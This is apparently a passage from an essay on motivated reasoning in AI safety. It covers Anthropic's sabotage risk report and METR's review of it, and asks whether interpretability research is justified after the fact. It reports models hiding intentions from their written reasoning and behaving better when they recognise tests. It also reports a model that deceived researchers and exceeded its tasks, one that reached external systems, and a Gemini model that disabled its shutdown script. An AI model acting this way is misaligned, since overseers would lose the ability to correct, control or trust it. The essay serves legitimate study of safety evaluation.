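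Some of Anthropic's tests could plainly have gone the other way and counted against its verdict. In one, Opus 4 had to complete a harmful side task while appearing to do an innocent main task. When it reasoned in writing first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. If it had completed the side task without mentioning it, that would have undermined the second claim. Anthropic also ends with a list of findings that would cast doubt on its conclusions unless further investigation resolved them. One is a study showing that a model of this ability can get through the whole audit undetected and still carry out one of the nine pathways. Another is a method that more than halves the model's failure rate on any of the sabotage tests.

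That list mainly concerns whether the conclusions still hold for later models, and it has had some effect. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met the conditions but that two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, did not. It had already released both newer models, so excluding them limited what Anthropic could claim but didn't keep either model from customers.

The release of Opus 4 did not depend on the report's verdict either. Customers had been using the model for five months when the verdict came out, and Anthropic's policy did not require a report, since the company had determined that Opus 4 fell below the relevant capability threshold. The authors might still have reached a verdict of high risk, but that would have meant announcing that a product already on sale was dangerous.

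The history of the argument is also awkward for Anthropic. Bowman says the team first planned to give three largely independent arguments: that the model is not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it does not intend any, and that the company would catch it if it tried. Such a plan is attractive because it fails only if all three arguments are wrong. If each had a one in ten chance of being wrong, and their errors were unrelated, that would happen only one time in a thousand.

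The team found the plan unworkable. Without monitoring, current models are capable enough to do a fair amount of harm through simple sabotage. The argument about intentions almost worked, but it could not exclude rare cases in which an unusual situation makes a model act out of character. The argument about catching the model failed because no leading developer had all the necessary infrastructure. The team replaced the three arguments with a few dozen smaller claims that support one another. Anthropic acknowledges that weakening its evidence on capabilities, its evidence on alignment or its safeguards could increase the risk substantially.

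By Schwitzgebel and Ellis's first test, this looks a little like rationalization, because the planned argument failed and other arguments replaced it, but the verdict was still that the risk was very low. The explanation may also be innocent, since a researcher can have good grounds for a belief even if the first attempt to set them out in a neat structure fails. Bowman also described the failure publicly, which a clever arguer would have had good reason not to do.

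The reviews give better reason to trust the verdict. An internal Anthropic team with access to the same information checked the facts and wrote a critique. It disagreed with some of the framing but not with the conclusion. METR, which had no financial relationship with Anthropic, saw the passages Anthropic redacted for the public and could request further evidence. In its final review, METR still listed three significant and nine minor issues but agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic published both reviews.

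METR's questions also led Anthropic to find an error. Anthropic relied partly on reading the reasoning that the model writes before it acts, which is less informative if training has taught the model to keep bad intentions out of it. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model to do this, but when METR asked for details, it investigated and found that this may not have been true. It revised parts of the report and changed how it trained newer models. The mistake favoured the claim of safety, and it might well have gone uncorrected if no outsider had questioned it.

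Nearly all of METR's other objections also concern places where Anthropic was too confident of safety. We would expect this if the authors were leaning towards a favourable verdict, but reviewers looking for danger will also naturally find more errors in that direction. METR also asked Anthropic to say more clearly which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence had come out differently. Readers cannot easily work this out on their own.

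METR's agreement deserves more weight than Anthropic's verdict because METR had less to gain from it. But the review was not fully independent. METR relied on much of the same evidence as Anthropic, could not verify some of the company's figures, and had managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers. Anthropic also had the right to review the text before publication, although it changed nothing. A dishonest developer could probably have misled reviewers in METR's position.

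The strongest reason to believe the verdict may be that Opus 4 was not very capable, which its ordinary failures made hard to dispute. That reason is weaker for later models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found weak reasoning in multiple places. METR's main disagreement was again about whether the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results.

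The exercise changed things inside the company, as the York group would hope. Bowman mentions a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking, which turned out to matter for two or three of the nine pathways.

### When findings change decisions

Greenblatt assumed that a company would probably carry on if it could not make a good safety case. In 2026, OpenAI twice held back after its models misbehaved. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful behaviour. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during a test of its hacking skills, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

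In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards.

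The Opus 4 report could not supply this kind of evidence. The tests came before the decision, and OpenAI acted on a bad result. But this is only one case, and the decision cost OpenAI fairly little. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it already had a strong product on sale, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so commercial caution might have led to the same choice. The decision also didn't depend on a safety case, since a failed test against an internal standard was enough.

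OpenAI has since moved towards requiring safety cases. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, along with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. It said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

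These reviews happen while a bad finding can still stop something, which partly addresses the York group's complaint about arguments written after the fact. Whether they stop anything depends on how willing the reviewers are to say no.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's launches, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's complaint is evidence about the conditions in which people wrote the reports, but it does not show that any of their conclusions were false. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports OpenAI's answer in at least one instance.

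A company can also try to bind itself before it sees the evidence. Anthropic did this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. The Opus 4 report was practice for one such commitment. Bowman and colleagues explain that, for models above a certain capability threshold, the policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk to acceptable levels.

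In February 2026, Anthropic loosened the policy, dropping its promise to stop unilaterally if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Opus 4 report with three others, defended the change. The main argument for it was that a halt by one careful company would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on.

A firm commitment to stop makes it harder for a company to choose its standard after seeing the results, but it also gives employees a strong motive to conclude that a model falls just below the threshold. A looser policy reduces the temptation to misjudge the model because less depends on the judgement, but it also makes an unfavourable judgement less likely to stop anything. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets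 off an alarm.

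## Research directions justified after they were chosen

Some people in AI alignment say that many researchers choose what to study for poor reasons. On this view, a researcher picks a topic because it is tractable, prestigious, easy to fund or familiar, and only afterwards writes a theory of impact, which explains how the research is supposed to reduce the risk from AI. If so, the theory of impact is like the arguments that Yudkowsky's clever arguer adds above a conclusion already written, and writing it well does not make the project any more likely to help.

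Yudkowsky made a version of this charge in 2022, in a 43-point list explaining why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that almost everyone in the field worked on problems where they could appear to succeed and publish a paper. He asked why they would try something harder and probably fail if they could get funding that way. That July, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares asked whether each of about a dozen research plans would still work if an AI system's abilities suddenly spread far beyond its training but its good behaviour did not. He concluded that most of the field wasn't trying to solve that problem.

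Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares cites "The Bottom Line" when making the charge, and only Yudkowsky says much about motives. Soares calls the researchers virtuous and objects to what their plans leave out, an objection that would hold even if they had all chosen their directions impartially.

### The case of interpretability

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is a good test case because its researchers have publicly explained their reasons several times. Soares exempted it from his complaint, although he thought its researchers' goals were not ambitious enough to solve the problem he cared about most.

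Neel Nanda was already working as an interpretability researcher at Anthropic when he compiled *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). He spent one to three hours writing down 19 arguments he had heard for why interpretability would reduce the risk of catastrophe. They include that it could be used to check a finished model for deception, help regulators, and give other alignment researchers better data. One entry is the question of whether the field needs a theory of impact at all.

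Nanda later commented that it is better to have many reasons in mind than to work backwards from one "fragile theory of change". Having many reasons protects a project from the failure of any one of them, but this applies to bad projects as well as good ones, since a researcher with 19 reasons can find several of them wrong and carry on as before.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued against nearly every item on the list. He thought other methods usually do each job better. For example, he said interpretability had not helped anyone get around ChatGPT's safeguards and was far from being able to detect deception. He also thought a list of benefits was not enough, because understanding models better could help companies build more powerful ones.

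Segerie's account of how he chose his field fits the charge closely. He had a background in mathematics and machine learning, asked himself "how can I recycle that?", and took up interpretability without asking many more questions. At an advanced training programme in AI safety in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. That figure doesn't show why other people chose it, and a field might be popular because it is promising.

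By 2024, many interpretability researchers were working on sparse autoencoders. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, most of which a person can't interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a few active components, which researchers hoped would each match a recognisable concept. They often judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the list and how few components they used, but improvement on these measures didn't establish that the components were useful.

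In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a group that by then included Nanda, tried a different test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals, the method should already make something new possible. They tested it on recognising prompts from users who want to do harm, even when the prompt contains an unfamiliar jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards), because they expected it to have an advantage on this task.

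The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers directly. It was nearly perfect, including on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A classifier that used only one component of a sparse autoencoder could not even fit the training examples. One that used about 20 components could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. To make the comparison fairer, the team trained the autoencoders further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. The extra training favoured the method they had hoped would win, which makes the linear probe's better performance more convincing.

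*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on several tasks where SAEs had first looked promising. Two members of the DeepMind team co-wrote it, so it was not a fully independent check. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Promising results repeatedly misled them until they looked hard for a strong alternative to compare against.

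### Did the results change the direction?

Google DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. In late 2025 the team went further and, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

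The team also changed its daily work, which now starts with the simplest method, even if that means never looking inside the model. When a Gemini model disabled a script that was going to shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. In working this way, the team concedes a good deal to Segerie, who had said that most jobs are easier without interpretability.

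The team still asks how interpretability researchers can have the most impact, and answers partly by pointing to their "comparative advantage", meaning the skills, tools and habits of mind they already have. This is close to Segerie's question about recycling his background. The question is reasonable for people who have spent years in a field, but nearly any experimental result would have left them with a comparative advantage in something. So although the results changed the team's methods and goal, they could hardly have shown that its members should leave the field.

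The new justification has better evidence behind it than the 2022 list had. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the rate of misbehaviour on its existing alignment tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team acknowledges that suppressing the signal might have caused some of the misbehaviour, though it doubts this. Nanda (2025) used the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for research that people can check on today's models.

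Sparse autoencoders have also acquired a new justification. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that they may be weak at acting on concepts people already know but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. This argument came after the negative results, but it had some evidence behind it, since Smith and colleagues had found their autoencoders useful for spotting flaws in their own data. It also leads to testable predictions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on an artificial problem whose true features were known, and three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features. This casts some doubt on their use for discovery, although a tool that misses most features might still find a few that nobody had thought of.

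Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that it replaces one bad way of selecting research with another. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers will keep work that beats a simpler method, whether or not it produces understanding.

### Tests that cannot change a decision

The DeepMind team says it learned little in its first six months of work on sparse autoencoders about how promising they were. It could measure the error in reconstructing a model's activations, but didn't know how much error was too much. Without such a threshold, a disappointing score gave the team reason to improve the method but little basis for abandoning it.

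Research on safety tests can have a similar fault. Greenblatt worried that a company would probably carry on even if its researchers could not make a good safety case. In the same way, a researcher might build a test for deceptive models with the theory of impact that developers won't release a model that fails. If developers would release it anyway, the theory of impact is false, even if the test is excellent science.

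Segerie quotes a related objection from Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind. If an audit finds that a model is safe, releasing it without the audit would have done no harm. If the audit finds that the model is dangerous and the company holds it back, a less careful company may release something similar. An audit can still help by showing developers what to repair or by persuading a government to act. A researcher who expects an audit to help in one of these ways should say so before the results arrive, because it is easy to think of another way after the first has failed.

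### How people choose and test evidence

*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (Seth Herd, 2026) reviews the psychology behind these worries. Herd studied bias in intelligence analysis for a US government research programme and moved to alignment in 2022. He expects bias to have more influence where there is less direct evidence, and there is very little direct evidence about AI systems that don't exist yet.

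According to Herd, a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.92 for choosing material that agrees with one's views over material that does not. He takes this to mean that people select almost twice as much evidence for their side as against it.

People also test unwelcome claims harder. Dawson and colleagues (2002) used a puzzle in which people choose cards to turn over to check a rule, and solving it requires turning over a card that could prove the rule false. Herd reports that about 15% of people looked for disconfirming evidence properly in the ordinary case, compared with about 50% when disproving the rule would remove a threat, such as a sign that they might die early. By this analogy, a researcher who has spent three years on a method would be less likely than a rival to look properly for evidence against it.

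Expertise does not seem to reduce motivated reasoning much. In Taber and Lodge's 2006 study of political arguments, the people with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. According to Herd, they used the extra time mostly to disparage those arguments.

Experimenters can detect motivated reasoning when they control the motive, as in the debating experiments that assigned people a side. An outsider reading a theory of impact has no such control. Herd describes a formal proof by Little (2025) for cases where an observer doesn't know what people believed beforehand and can only guess at their motives. In these cases, a reasoner with no motive but different prior beliefs could arrive at the same visible beliefs as any apparently motivated reasoner.

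Suppose two researchers read a negative result that is four times as likely if a method is useless as if it is useful. The first, who was 50% confident in the method, drops to 20%, while the second, who was 95% confident, drops only to 83%. Both have applied the odds rule correctly, though the second may look stubborn. To judge the second researcher, an outsider would need to know where the 95% came from.

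Herd also tries to estimate how much bias builds up as people frame a question, select, judge and remember evidence, and then learn from others who have done the same. He estimates that a belief that deserves 50% confidence rises to 58% for a very careful thinker, 69% for something like an average scientist, and 86% for a typical participant in a study. These figures are guesses. Herd calls his values for framing "pure wild guess", and he assumes without direct evidence that rating agreeable arguments 12% higher multiplies the odds by 1.12. Small biases plausibly add up when they all push in the same direction, but nobody has measured the total.

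### What the charge leaves standing

A researcher who admits to choosing a project on a hunch may still have chosen well, because an experienced researcher's hunches may be reliable. According to work by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that Herd cites, reliable intuition needs an environment with stable patterns, plenty of practice, and rapid, clear feedback. Researchers get that kind of feedback when debugging a model, but almost none when guessing which research will matter for a future superintelligence. An appeal to intuition is therefore a better defence for a choice of experiment than for a choice of route to safety.

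Some researchers think it is a mistake to demand a theory of impact. Replying to Segerie's essay, Richard Ngo called this the wrong type of reasoning to apply to novel research, since big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the same point, saying that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

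Choosing a project is also a much weaker claim than saying it will work. A researcher may think a project has a 2% chance of success and still be right to choose it, if the alternatives are worse. Soares said he would start to feel hopeful about a hundred fairly uncorrelated research agendas, even if he doubted each of them. If each had a 2% chance of success and they were fully independent, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would succeed, but if they all depended on the same mistaken assumption, none would.

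Motives therefore matter more for a field than for any one researcher. One person who picks interpretability because it suits a mathematician does little harm, but when most newcomers choose for the same reason, the field no longer spreads its work across varied directions. The DeepMind team similarly expects curiosity-driven science to be over-represented, because many researchers find it the most appealing.

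### Optimists, pessimists and people inside the companies

People have obvious reasons to want to believe that AI will go well, particularly if their careers depend on building it. Herd points out that pessimists have attachments too, whether to their theories, their group, or an image of themselves as people willing to face doom. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he had been working on the problem for 21 years, and it would be painful to conclude after that long that it was easy. The motives on either side are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

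Herd's comparison of two forecasts shows how an early choice can influence the answer without any dishonesty. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Soares listed three conditions that must all hold for things to go well, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. With invented numbers, six steps to catastrophe at 60% each give a 5% chance of catastrophe, while three conditions for a good outcome at 40% each give a 94% chance of catastrophe. Someone who prefers either answer can get close to it by choosing how to divide up the question.

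The same suspicion applies to people who do safety work at the companies building the most advanced models. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety reported that month that Coxon said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave these companies.

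Someone can believe the danger is large and still make a case for staying. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. Staff have access to unreleased models, training data and computing power that outsiders lack. The work on Sonnet 4.5 helped repair a safety test before the model's release, and OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal findings can sometimes stop a launch.

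Segerie, however, suspects that some of the safety research at big companies serves to legitimise their work on more powerful systems. In 2022, Soares had noticed a few people who helped make AI more capable so that they could "stay near the action".

An employee with a good salary and friends at the company would like the case for staying to be true, and can probably find an example to support it in any year. Someone who resigns gives up a lot, which is some evidence that they are sincere but not that they are right. Outsiders also see a filtered sample, because a resignation with a public warning makes news and an ordinary decision to stay does not. Both sides have real arguments, and an employee can't decide between them by asking which side has purer motives. The employee would learn more by asking what the company would have to do before they would leave.

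### Naming the stopping result

Researchers can similarly ask themselves what result would end their project. They need to write the answer down before they see the data, and the result has to be one that could really happen. This is like agreeing to act on a mechanic's verdict about squealing brakes before taking the car in.

Suppose a project has a 30% chance of being useful, and the researcher devises a test that 80% of useful projects and 20% of useless ones would pass. If the researcher accepts the result either way, a pass raises the chance that the project is useful to 63%, and a failure lowers it to 10%. If the researcher instead explains away half of all failures and counts them as passes, a reported pass raises the chance only to 39%.

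The DeepMind team uses a version of this rule for exploratory work. It sets a time limit in advance, often two weeks, and looks for signs that the direction is working. The researcher should ideally discuss the outcome with someone outside the project, and should extend the time only once if there is still no concrete task on which the idea helps. The team lets researchers choose that task after they have had the idea, so a worthless idea can still seem to work. If such an idea has a 5% chance of looking good on any one task, a researcher who tries 20 independent tasks has a 64% chance of finding at least one on which it looks good. The researcher can guard against this by confirming the result on a new task named beforehand.

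Two weeks is too short for some projects, and the team accepts that research with slower feedback needs longer. A theorist might allow three years and name a result that would show the approach had failed, such as a proof that the central idea cannot work or a lack of progress on a simplified version of the problem. If no result would end the project, the researcher can still pursue it out of curiosity but should not present the theory of impact as the reason.

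An employee at a frontier company can name in advance an event, rather than a result, that would make them leave. In 2025, someone at Anthropic might have written, "I will leave if the company drops its promise to stop when it cannot put adequate safeguards in place." Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. The employee might have had a good reason to stay, perhaps that one company halting alone achieves little, but would have had to explain why that reason had not seemed decisive a year earlier.
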